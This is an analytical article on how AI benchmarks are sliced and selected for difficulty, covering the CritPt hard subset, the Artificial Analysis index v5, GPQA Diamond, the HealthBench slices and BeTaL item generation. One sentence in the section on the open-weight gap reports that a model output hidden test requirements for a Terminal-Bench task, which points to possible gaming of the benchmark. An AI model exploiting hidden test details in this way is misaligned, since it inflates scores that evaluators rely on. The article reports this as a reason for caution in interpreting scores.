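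## CritPt and the Artificial Analysis index: dropping what every leading model solves

Artificial Analysis has also dropped solved problems from a benchmark, but by a different rule. The benchmark is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. In October 2026 the company removed the 30 problems that seven leading models had all solved on every attempt, so each of those models lost the same number of successes. The other 40 problems became one of the nine parts of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average that it uses to rank models.

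### Why the first version stuck at a third

More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote CritPt, in a project led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. According to Epoch AI, its 71 challenges resemble entry-level research projects, and experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each one. Each answer, such as a formula, a list of numbers or a Python function, must be hard to guess and easy for a program to check.

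In the first tests by CritPt's developers, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 5.7%, or around 10% with coding tools. CritPt joined version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. GPT-5.2 then led with 11.6% and several models solved nothing, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Scores later rose to about a third and stayed there. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.3%, and GPT-6 Astra did no better, as Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. Each model attempts each of the 70 problems five times, so the leading score equals 125 correct answers out of 350, only 12 more than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

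The marking seems to have lowered CritPt scores more than the difficulty of the physics did. Ansari and colleagues, who included CritPt in an audit of physics benchmarks, reviewed 56 of its 70 problems and found faults in 21. They repaired 19 and dropped two. The official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems with their original wording and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after the repairs.

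The official answer key or grader had probably rejected many correct answers. The gap is too large to come from an easy selection of 56 problems. The official 32.3% is equivalent to 22.6 solved problems, so even if all of those were among the 56, the official score on them would have been only 40%. Tools can't explain all of the gap either. GPT-5.6 Sol had tools only in the audit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in either test, and its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% after the repairs.

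The audit could have erred in the models' favour, because only one person reviewed each problem and reviewers could use AI. However, Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% with those corrections. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but the two efforts agree closely.

All six models in the audit stayed in the same order after the corrections, but the gaps between them grew. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 8.9 to 20.8 points.

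### The arithmetic of removing thirty problems

CritPt's developers then revised the problems, and Artificial Analysis tests models on this second version with a tool for running Python code offline. Its announcement of Intelligence Index v5 defines the "hard subset" as the 70 problems minus the 30 that seven unnamed frontier models solved in all five attempts.

The rule removes a problem only if all 35 answers to it are correct. If each attempt at a problem independently has a 98% chance of success, the chance of 35 successes is 0.98³⁵, or 49%, so about half of such problems would stay in. The hard subset probably contains some problems that are easy for most of the seven models.

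If a model solves all 30 of the removed problems and a fraction h of the other 40, its score on the whole set is

(30 + 40h) / 70

| Model | Score on the 40 | Average number solved | Score on all 70, if it solves the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 28.8 | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 27.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 24.4 | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 18.0 | 69% |

The assumption in the last column is less safe for models outside the seven, but the results are plausible because they are in the same range as the corrected scores from the two audits.

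Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 11 points on the 40-problem hard subset and by 6.3 points on all 70 problems. Both leads come from solving 4.4 more problems on average. Removing the other 30 problems multiplies the gap between any two models that solve all 30 by 70/40, or 1.75, but provides no new evidence about which model is better.

The ordinary formula for independent scores can make dropping the easy problems seem to strengthen the evidence slightly. If the results are treated as one attempt per problem, the gap is 0.95 standard errors on the 70 problems and 1.05 on the 40. The gap grows because the formula treats the number of easy problems in the set as random, although that number affects both models equally. A paired comparison removes nearly all of this difference. Neither figure is strong evidence that Astra is better at physics, though the real standard error is somewhat smaller because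 the scores average five attempts.

Dropping the 30 problems also loses very little information about these models. By the item information formula, even if the models' true success rate on them is 99%, the 30 problems together provide about as much information as 1.2 problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving. Removing them is much safer than removing the 800 items in the earlier example, which the weaker model solved 95% of the time.

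Weaker models lose far more. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two smaller models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 40% and 28% on the corrected problems. Suppose two models with about those scores solve mostly the easier problems:

| Hypothetical model | Solved of the removed 30 | Solved of the other 40 | Score on all 70 | Score on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 3 | 40% | 7.5% |
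| Y | 18 | 2 | 29% | 5% |

X leads by eight problems on the whole set but by only one on the hard subset, where both models score close to zero. A developer of small models would learn much less from the hard-subset score. Artificial Analysis lists the full 70 problems as a separate evaluation, so this information can remain available, but it doesn't count toward the index.

### Cheaper runs and a wider scale

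The clearest gain is lower cost. Five attempts at each of 40 problems take 200 runs instead of 350, a cut of 43%. The saving in money is probably smaller, because easy problems tend to cost less to run.

The subset also makes room for improvement easier to see. Astra scores 84% on the full set and 72% on the subset, so its distance from a perfect score grows from 16 points to 28, although it has the same 11.2 problems left to solve. The subset scores of 72% and 61% show more clearly how the leaders differ, but the full-set scores of 84% and 78% are the better measure of how much of this kind of physics a model can do. Failure counts would show the difference between the leaders equally well without a special subset, because Opus 5.5 fails 39% more often than Astra whether one counts 40 problems or 70.

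Dropping the 30 problems widens gaps in the index. The remaining subset has a weight of 10%, so an 11-point gap on it adds 1.1 points to the index gap. If all 70 problems counted, the same difference in problems solved would add only 0.63 points. For models that solve all 30, dropping them widens index gaps as much as keeping them and raising CritPt's weight from 10% to 17.5% would.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, the selection also concentrates any errors left in the answer key. If four of the 70 problems had wrong answers in the key and all four stayed in the subset, they would make up 5.7% of the whole set but 10% of the subset. Some of the remaining room for improvement may therefore be unreachable.

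The reachable part may not last long. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. Its organisers spent about half a year collecting them and had to raise the difficulty with each new generation of models. When they released the set in October, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for under $3 each on average. Some of its answers differed from the reference answers, and several contributors then found small mistakes in their own calculations. Suvrat Raju, the physicist who began the project, does not plan a second edition.

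### The index as a larger selection

Artificial Analysis makes the same kind of choice about whole benchmarks. On 4 September 2026, it removed GPQA Diamond from its index because the benchmark was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3, released three days later, replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a newer version of Terminal-Bench (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*). Version 5 came out on 27 October. The sizes and weights below are from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

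| Benchmark | Task | Items | Weight | Change from v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | Kept |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in business software | 657 | 5% | Kept |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | Kept |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs | 66 | 10% | Kept |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | New |
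| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 70 | 15% | New |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | Revised and cut |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall | 3,000 | 15% | Revised |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% | Replaced Humanity's Last Exam |

Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks from its index: GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations; SciCode, which tests scientific programming; and AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long texts. Benchmarks kept from v4.3 make up only 35% of the new index's weight.

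The company treated AA-Omniscience differently from CritPt. It removed saturated questions and public ones, but it also added new questions and revised faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the benchmark's own scale, with a median drop of 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. Because the company made all the changes at once, these figures don't show whether those models had depended on easy questions, public questions or mistakes in the answer key.

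Version 5 also relies heavily on all-or-nothing marking, another way to make a test harder without finding harder items. In GDP.pdf, a response earns credit only if it meets all of the task's criteria, about 13 on average. Suppose one model meets each criterion 92% of the time and another 90%. If the criteria are independent, the models pass about 35% and 26% of the tasks, so a 2-point gap becomes a gap of about 8 points. As with the hard subset, the wider gap isn't stronger evidence of a difference between the models. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the 8-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, while the original 2-point gap, measured on all 1,275 criteria, would be about 1.8.

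In practice, failures within a task tend to occur together, so the true difference in precision is smaller. All-or-nothing marking also suits work that is useless if any part is wrong. FrontierCode gives zero to a change that fails any blocking check, and a Terminal-Bench-Science task passes only if all its tests pass. These three benchmarks have 35% of the weight.

Version 5 uses harder material, but it did not lower every score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, 53 points in v4.3 and 57 in v5. The corrected CritPt could account for much of that increase. Replacing a CritPt score of about 32% with one of about 72%, at a weight of 10%, adds 4 points to the index. The hard subset of CritPt's second version is thus much easier to score on than the whole first version, so the jump is not evidence of progress in physics.

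### From 3 points to 12

In v4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader. In v5 the gap grew to 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

Both figures probably compare the same two models, since the announcement also compares other recent models on both versions of the test. If so, the whole increase comes from changes to the test. If the 3-point figure dates from before Opus 5.5 came out, part of the increase could reflect a stronger leading model.

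The scores on four benchmarks show where the gap comes from. Kimi's FrontierCode score is from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), and the other scores are from Artificial Analysis' announcement.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
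| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 15% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

These four benchmarks, all new or changed in v5, account for 11.5 of the 12 points in the gap. The two models are roughly level on the other half of the index, and Kimi leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. If the two entirely new benchmarks were removed and the remaining weights scaled up to total 100%, the gap would be about 7 points.

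Kimi's gap to the leader grew partly because v5 spreads scores more widely. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points in v4.3 to 29 in v5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Because these comparisons use the same models on both versions, they show roughly how much wider the new scale is. Multiplying the old 3-point gap by the same factors gives 4.4 to 6 points. The rest of the increase would have to come from tests that are particularly hard for Kimi, or from a change of leader. Dropping the 30 solved CritPt problems explains very little of it, adding 0.7 points to the gap if Kimi solves all of them and less if it fails some.

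Another possible explanation is that models that had done well on public tests did worse on private ones. Artificial Analysis raised the weight on private items or hidden answers from 40% in v4.2 to 60% in v5, partly to prevent gaming. But it lists HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science as public, and they contribute 6.9 of the 11.5 points. HLE-Diamond is also a refined version of an exam whose questions have been public since January 2025. Kimi's high score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 calls for some caution too, because in experiments by Qin and colleagues, the same model output hidden test requirements for a task in the Terminal-Bench series.

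The wider gap may well be a better description of how the models compare on long, demanding work, but it is poor evidence that open models are falling behind over time. Showing that would require comparing models on a fixed set of tests or a common scale such as the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The gap also depends on which models count as open. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 27 October but planned to do so by 4 November. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

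## Slices defined by rule: GPQA Diamond, HealthBench Hard and later designs

GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in September 2026, is a slice of a larger benchmark, and its developers chose the questions by a rule about how people had answered them. Later benchmarks have used rules based on models' scores, statistics for each item, or school-leavers' results in a national exam. The rule affects what a score on the slice means, and one common rule makes the tested models look weaker than they are.

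### GPQA Diamond: experts agree and other people fail

GPQA (2023), short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It comes as an extended set, a main set of 448 questions and the 198-question Diamond set. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

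A question qualified for Diamond if both of the experts who tried it chose the answer marked correct and most of the non-experts did not. Requiring non-experts to fail makes the set hard, but on its own it would also select questions with wrong answer keys, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. Requiring both experts to match the key helps remove those questions. Suppose 10% of questions have a wrong key, and an expert picks the keyed answer 70% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. Both experts then match the key on 49% of the sound questions but only 4% of the faulty ones, which cuts the faulty share from 10% to 0.9%. If the non-expert condition then removes half of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises to only 1.8%. The benefit is smaller if experts tend to share the question writer's misconceptions.

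*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found few suspect questions in Diamond. It flagged items where the responses of many models pointed to an answer other than the key. These made up 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of all 19,164 items in the audit. No one qualified checked the six, so they may be sound questions with a tempting wrong option.

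The rule probably explains much of why Diamond became the commonly quoted score. Diamond was harder than the main set and had a more reliable answer key, whereas the hardest part of a benchmark usually has the least reliable one. It was also cheaper to run and easy to mark. When Diamond was released, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, compared with 25% for guessing, so later models had plenty of room to improve. Reporting Diamond then became a habit, because developers who want to compare a new model with its rivals need the score those rivals published. Epoch AI collected developers' own GPQA scores for models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that most were close to its own measurements.

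Using Diamond for the headline score makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large as on the main set. The validators' scores on Diamond also don't show how well other experts would do, because the validators' answers decided which questions were included. But the selection didn't use a model, so Diamond has no built-in bias against a model used as a filter.

Diamond can no longer rank the best models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because it is saturated, according to a notice on its *GPQA Diamond* page. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. First and third place are one and a half questions apart on a 198-question test. The leader missed nine questions, and about seven of the 198 answer keys would be wrong if all the errors the audit flagged were real and equally common across the whole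 set.

### HealthBench: three sets for three questions

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how models respond in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A grading model checks a response against each criterion, and the response's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes two slices. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time, so it leaves room for improvement. HealthBench Consensus has the 3,671 conversations with at least one criterion on which physicians agreed, and it tests whether a model gets those agreed essentials right. The full set measures general quality. The headline score was usually for the full set, and the evaluation code in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*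 runs the full set unless the user asks for a slice.

OpenAI published results on all three sets in 2025, along with error rates for the urgent cases in Consensus.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus | Errors in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3% | 25.5% | 94.3% | 1.8% |
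| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% | 11.2% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 20.6% |

The seven models rank in the same order on Hard as on the full set, mostly with larger gaps between them. GPT-5 thinking leads o3 by 7.4 points on the full set and by 14.6 on Hard. But Hard has a fifth as many conversations, so if scores vary about as much from one conversation to the next, its standard error is about 2.2 times as large (√5). None of the gaps between neighbours in the table grew by more than a factor of about 2.0, so the full set gave stronger evidence of differences between these models.

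Consensus ranks the models differently. Its total scores are close together, but error rates in urgent cases vary more widely. o4-mini and o1 are 0.3 points apart overall, yet o1 makes errors in 18.5% of urgent cases and o4-mini in 11.2%. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* tests a medical assistant only on Hard, partly because of its relevance to high-stakes situations. The urgent cases test performance in those situations more directly. o3 beats GPT-5 main by 6 points on Hard but makes almost twice as many errors in urgent cases.

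By July 2026, scores on both the full HealthBench set and HealthBench Hard had stopped improving. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both scores adjusted for answer length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. It also includes HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark on which scores are still rising.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Hard, unadjusted | Average length on Hard, in characters | Professional |
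|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 2,880 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 25.4 | 41.4 | 4,049 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 2,585 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 29.1 | 30.3 | 2,161 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 1,751 | 60.5 |

HealthBench Hard is the set most sensitive to response length. The length adjustment subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, compared with 2.99 on the full set and 0.20 on Consensus. If that is a fair estimate of how much extra text raises scores, a model could gain nearly 8 points on Hard by writing another 1,000 characters. The adjustment lowers GPT-5.1's score by 16 points because its answers are long.

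OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models. HealthBench Hard would then have a ceiling near a third of the available points, leaving much less room for improvement than its low scores suggest. Noise is a plausible explanation, since the conversations with low scores may be the ones where the criteria are unclear or good doctors would disagree. But newer models also write shorter answers, which may lower their scores even after the adjustment for length.

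Now that scores on the full set have stopped rising, OpenAI recommends a new benchmark, Professional, for measuring progress, rather than the Hard slice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes Professional as a deliberately hard test of consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI says gains on Professional had predicted gains in its other held-out tests much better. The recommendation may well be right, but those tests are internal, so outsiders can't check the main evidence for it. Professional is also where OpenAI's newest model improved most, by 8.7 points over GPT-5.5 compared with 1.6 on Hard.

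### Keeping a reserve of unsolved items

Some developers plan for saturation when they first build the test. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF files. To answer a question, a model has to search the files and find the right pages. The developers calculated each question's difficulty (the average accuracy of the tested models) and discrimination (the correlation between success on that question and a model's overall performance).

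They then built a test set of 500 questions. They reserved 100 places for the hardest questions, which no current model could solve, regardless of discrimination. To fill the rest, they sorted questions into difficulty bands and took those with the highest discrimination in each band. Model rankings on the test set correlate above 0.85 with rankings on all 2,250 questions, so some models change places.

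The main score includes the reserve. A model that solves none of it can score at most 80%, and a 10-point gap on the other 400 questions becomes an 8-point gap overall. For now, the 100 reserve questions make up a fifth of the test but provide almost no information. They will become useful when a better model can solve some of them. Solving 30, for example, would add 6 points to its score on the scale everyone already uses, without a new version or an extra tier.

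Choosing the reserve is difficult because a question that every model fails has no defined correlation with overall performance, so statistics can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. In the pool for MMGist, over a quarter of the items that no model solved were defective. MADQA's developers reduced this risk by reviewing the questions that no baseline model or human participant had answered correctly. They replaced fewer than 1% and extended the accepted answers for fewer than 5%.

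Some of the reserved questions may also be there by chance. If ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a question, all ten will fail 35% of the time. The same models might solve a few of the 100 on a second attempt, so the first points scored on the reserve are not clear evidence of progress.

### Small hard sets with human checks

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) made hard slices the main result. Its 6,232 tasks require a model to apply written rules to a case, for instance to calculate someone's tax or an airline's baggage fee. Dou and colleagues filtered the tasks automatically, then had people validate the hard ones over several rounds. They held out some of the hard tasks for testing and returned the rest to the training data.

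| Domain | All tasks | Hard set | Standard error of a 50% accuracy on the hard set, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, calculations | 100 | 35 | 8.5 |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | 9.1 |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 5.6 |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 5.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 9.4 |

The hard sets contain 251 tasks, or 4% of the total, so they are much cheaper to run. Dou and colleagues also argue that an average over thousands of tasks can hide meaningful differences. This is partly because housing law supplies 85% of the tasks. Reporting a separate score for each domain would fix that without discarding any tasks. The small sets can also hide differences, because their scores are imprecise. The best result on the tax calculations, 44.4% for OpenAI's o3, has a 95% interval from 29% to 60%. Dou and colleagues ran each task several times, which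 makes the result on those tasks more stable but doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks.

How hard these sets are also depends on how researchers ask the question. On the airline set, o3 scored 37.8% when it answered directly, 18.5% when it had to write a program in the logic language Prolog, and 90.8% when it was also given worked examples of such programs. Because the same model's score varies this much, the set may be testing familiarity with the format more than reasoning about rules.

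The housing results suggest a different problem. The questions have yes-or-no answers, and the score is macro-F1, an average that gives both answers equal weight. Random guessing scores about 50% if the two answers are equally common and somewhat less otherwise. When answering directly, all eight main models scored between 17% and 32%, which is too low to be explained by confusion alone. Scores far below guessing usually occur because the selected questions are ones on which models make the same mistake, or because the answer key contains errors. Human validation should have removed many of the errors in the key, so shared mistakes are the likelier explanation. Either way, a score of 20% on such a slice doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of housing law questions wrong in general.

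### What luck does to the worst-scoring half

The simplest rule is to test some models on a pool of items and keep the items they do worst on. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) does this for actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. AI models wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, and Schmidt kept the 100 on which the evaluated models had the lowest accuracy. The main multiple-choice result ranks the same models, 50 from eight providers, by their scores on those 100 questions.

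Using the same answers twice, to choose the items and then to score the models, makes the scores too low. Suppose eight models each have a 70% chance of solving every one of 200 questions. No question is harder than any other, but by luck seven models will solve one question and four another. The number of models that solve a question has an average of 5.6 and a standard deviation of

√(8 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 1.30

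In a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the lower half averages 0.8 standard deviations below the middle. The 100 lowest-scoring questions were therefore solved by about 4.6 of the eight models on average, or 57%. These are ordinary questions that the first eight models happened to get wrong more often, so a ninth model of the same ability would score 70% on them and seem to be 13 points better.

Testing more models makes each question's average more reliable, and chance matters less when the questions really differ in difficulty. The table extends the example to 50 models and to a pool of questions whose true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points. All the models are equally able, and their errors are independent given the question's difficulty.

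| Models used to select | Questions in the pool | Their score on the worst half | A new model's score on it | Difference due to luck, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Equally hard | 57% | 70% | 13 |
| 50 | Equally hard | 65% | 70% | 5 |
| 8 | Varied | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| 50 | Varied | 53% | 55% | 1 |

ActuBench resembles the last row, so luck probably lowered its average by only a point or two. The effect could be somewhat larger because some of the 50 models are closely related, such as the same model with and without extended reasoning. But the questions in the pool clearly differed in difficulty. The easiest question Schmidt kept had 94.1% accuracy across the models, so every question he dropped had at least that accuracy.

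ActuBench's larger problem is that its hardest half was still too easy. Four models scored 98% and a fifth scored 97%. One of the four, o3, may have had an advantage because it had also checked the questions and answers during production, and the pipeline had tried to fix the problems it flagged. On a separate set of 100 calculation questions without answer options, the best score was 87%. Schmidt attributes the lower score mainly to the open format, though the questions were also different.

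### Selecting on one set of results and reporting another

The remedy is to choose the items using one set of results and report a separate set. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing models. The top score on a leaderboard is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good the winner is. To measure this, the researchers split a benchmark's tasks at random, picked the top-ranked models on one half and scored them on the other. The second half had no influence on the choice, so its scores are unbiased.

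For hard items, the split has to be between runs or between models. A developer can run every model twice, use the first run to select the items, and report scores from the second. In the example with eight models, the second run would give the correct 70%. This removes the effect of luck in individual answers, but the selected items may still reflect the weaknesses of those eight models. To remove that effect too, the developer has to select items using some models and report scores for others, or score each model on items selected using the other models, as FinExam-10K does.

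Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested a selection in this way. They started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection leaving out one model at a time, and tested that model on the resulting questions. Most of the held-out models scored within 3 points of the six used for selection, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias is close to zero for models of middling ability.

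Their own figures suggest a modest bias. Gemma-3-27B was about 3.6 points behind the other six models on all 2,665 questions, yet it tied with them on the 1,696 selected questions. Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection, got 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the selected questions. It therefore solved about 918 of the 969 dropped questions, all of which the seven selecting models had solved by definition. If Qwen had solved all 969 and the same total number of questions, it would have scored 56% on the selected questions, so having no part in the selection raised its score there by about 3 points.

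Even a carefully selected slice may not stay difficult for long. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the 1,696 questions. Within six weeks, models were scoring above 74.6%. On the public leaderboard, 22 of the 108 models now do so, and the highest score is 91.6%.

### Difficulty measured on exam candidates

National exam results can measure a problem's difficulty without relying on any model. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 664 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of them, the exam authority had published the share of candidates who got the answer wrong. The paper classes these problems as easy if at most 50% of candidates got them wrong (148 problems), medium up to 75% (113), and hard above that (78).

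Each error rate is based on hundreds of thousands of candidates, so luck hardly affects which problems count as hard. The rates also existed before anyone tested a model, so the tiers can't favour or penalise one developer's models, and they don't change when better models appear.

The weakness is that people and models find different problems hard. The human error rate explains 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models answer without extended reasoning, and only 18% when they reason at length. The number of points that the examiners assigned to each problem explains even less, 15% and 5%. Some of the mismatch may arise because exam candidates work against the clock and because Park and colleagues turned the problems into short-answer questions to prevent guessing.

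A tier that is hard for people doesn't necessarily leave room for better models to score higher. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, scored 99.4% on the 339 problems, missing two, so no choice of tier could show that a later model is much better.

Human error rates are more useful for comparing the kinds of mistakes that models make. Park and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve seven problems out of ten. One fails the three that people find hardest, while the other solves those and fails three that most candidates get right. Someone choosing a mathematics tutor would want to know about this difference, but if only the hard tier were scored, the model that fails the easy problems would rank higher.

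## Generating items by machine at a chosen difficulty: BeTaL and LogiHard

Selecting hard items works only while the pool still contains some, and the Korean exam had almost none left for Gemini 3 Pro. A program that writes new items avoids this limit, and it can aim for a chosen difficulty by working in a loop:

1. Choose settings that should affect difficulty, such as the number of steps in a problem.
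2. Generate a small batch of items with answers.
3. Run one or more reference models on the batch.
4. Compare their score with the target, adjust the settings and return to step 2.
5. Once the score is close enough, generate the full benchmark with those settings and check the answers.

For ranking models, the best target is a score of about 50%, but it doesn't have to be exact. Items that a model solves 63% of the time still provide 93% as much information as items at 50%.

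Two projects from 2024 were forerunners. BenchBuilder uses a language model to pick demanding prompts from a large collection that people had typed into chatbots. AutoBencher has a language model propose topics and write questions, then uses the tested models' results to steer towards topics on which those models score poorly.

### BeTaL: a language model adjusts the settings

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, October 2025) introduced BeTaL, short for Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop. Most of the team works at Snorkel AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI. In BeTaL, people write a template with adjustable settings and a program that turns any settings into items with answers. A language model, called the designer, proposes settings and then improves them based on the reference model's score. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the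 settings that produced the score closest to the target.

They tried it on three tasks. The third extends τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service agents.

| Task | What the model has to do | Examples of settings | Items per round | Items in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sequences | Find operations that turn one number into another | Operations allowed, number of steps, size of the numbers | 10 | 75 |
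| Spatial reasoning | Track a board and two particles on it as they move and turn | Board size, kinds and numbers of moves | 250 | 500 |
| τ-bench airline | Search for flights and make bookings for a customer | Number of actions, passengers and bags | 30 | 50 |

The reference model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the targets were scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were each used in turn as the designer.

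In one run of the airline task, Claude Opus 4.1 aimed for a failure rate of 75%. In earlier rounds, it had tried four actions with two passengers and two bags, then five actions with two passengers and three bags, and o4-mini failed 70% of the tasks at each setting. For the next round, Opus chose a setting in between, with four actions, two passengers and three bags, reasoning that this "might push the failure rate slightly higher".

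That reasoning is weak, because the new setting lies between two that had given the same result. The loop is good at getting out of the wrong region, but its batches are too small for fine adjustments. With 30 tasks, a failure rate of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 points, so either of the earlier settings might already have been on target. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 75% would take about 600 tasks per setting.

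### How close the scores came to the target

Dsouza and colleagues report that BeTaL's average deviations from the target were 5.3 to 13.2 percentage points, which they describe as two to four times better than the three baselines. The first baseline tries random settings and variations on those that worked. In the other two, the designer proposes several settings without a running history of results. One then picks a setting by testing the reference model on small batches, and the other picks by using a statistical model trained on earlier results.

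This table compares BeTaL's average deviation in the final test with that of the best of the three baselines, in percentage points.

| Designer | Arithmetic: BeTaL / best baseline | Spatial: BeTaL / best baseline | Airline: BeTaL / best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 / 11.7 | 5.3 / 8.4 | 13.2 / 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 / 13.1 | 7.4 / 8.4 | 7.7 / 9.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.3 / 13.1 | 5.0 / 8.4 | 10.3 / 18.5 |

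BeTaL was closer to the target in all nine cases, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8. The larger factors come from comparisons with weaker baselines. Each result is based on three repetitions, and the uncertainty is large. For example, GPT-5's 5.3 on the spatial task has a margin of error of 12.8 points. BeTaL is probably better than random search, but these results don't show that it is much better.

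Part of the remaining deviation is measurement noise. Even with perfect settings, a final test of 50 airline tasks would miss the target by nearly 5 points on average. The deviation was also larger in the final test than during the search in eight of the nine cases. With GPT-5 as the designer, it rose from 5.3 to 13.2 points on the airline task. The best of the ten rounds had come close to the target partly by luck, which did not carry over to the new items in the final test.

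Feedback matters more than the designer's initial judgement. When the three designers had to choose settings for the spatial task from a single prompt, they all did worse than random choice. Random choice missed the target by 25.4 points on average, while GPT-5 missed by 45.3. With ten rounds of feedback, GPT-5 missed by 5.3.

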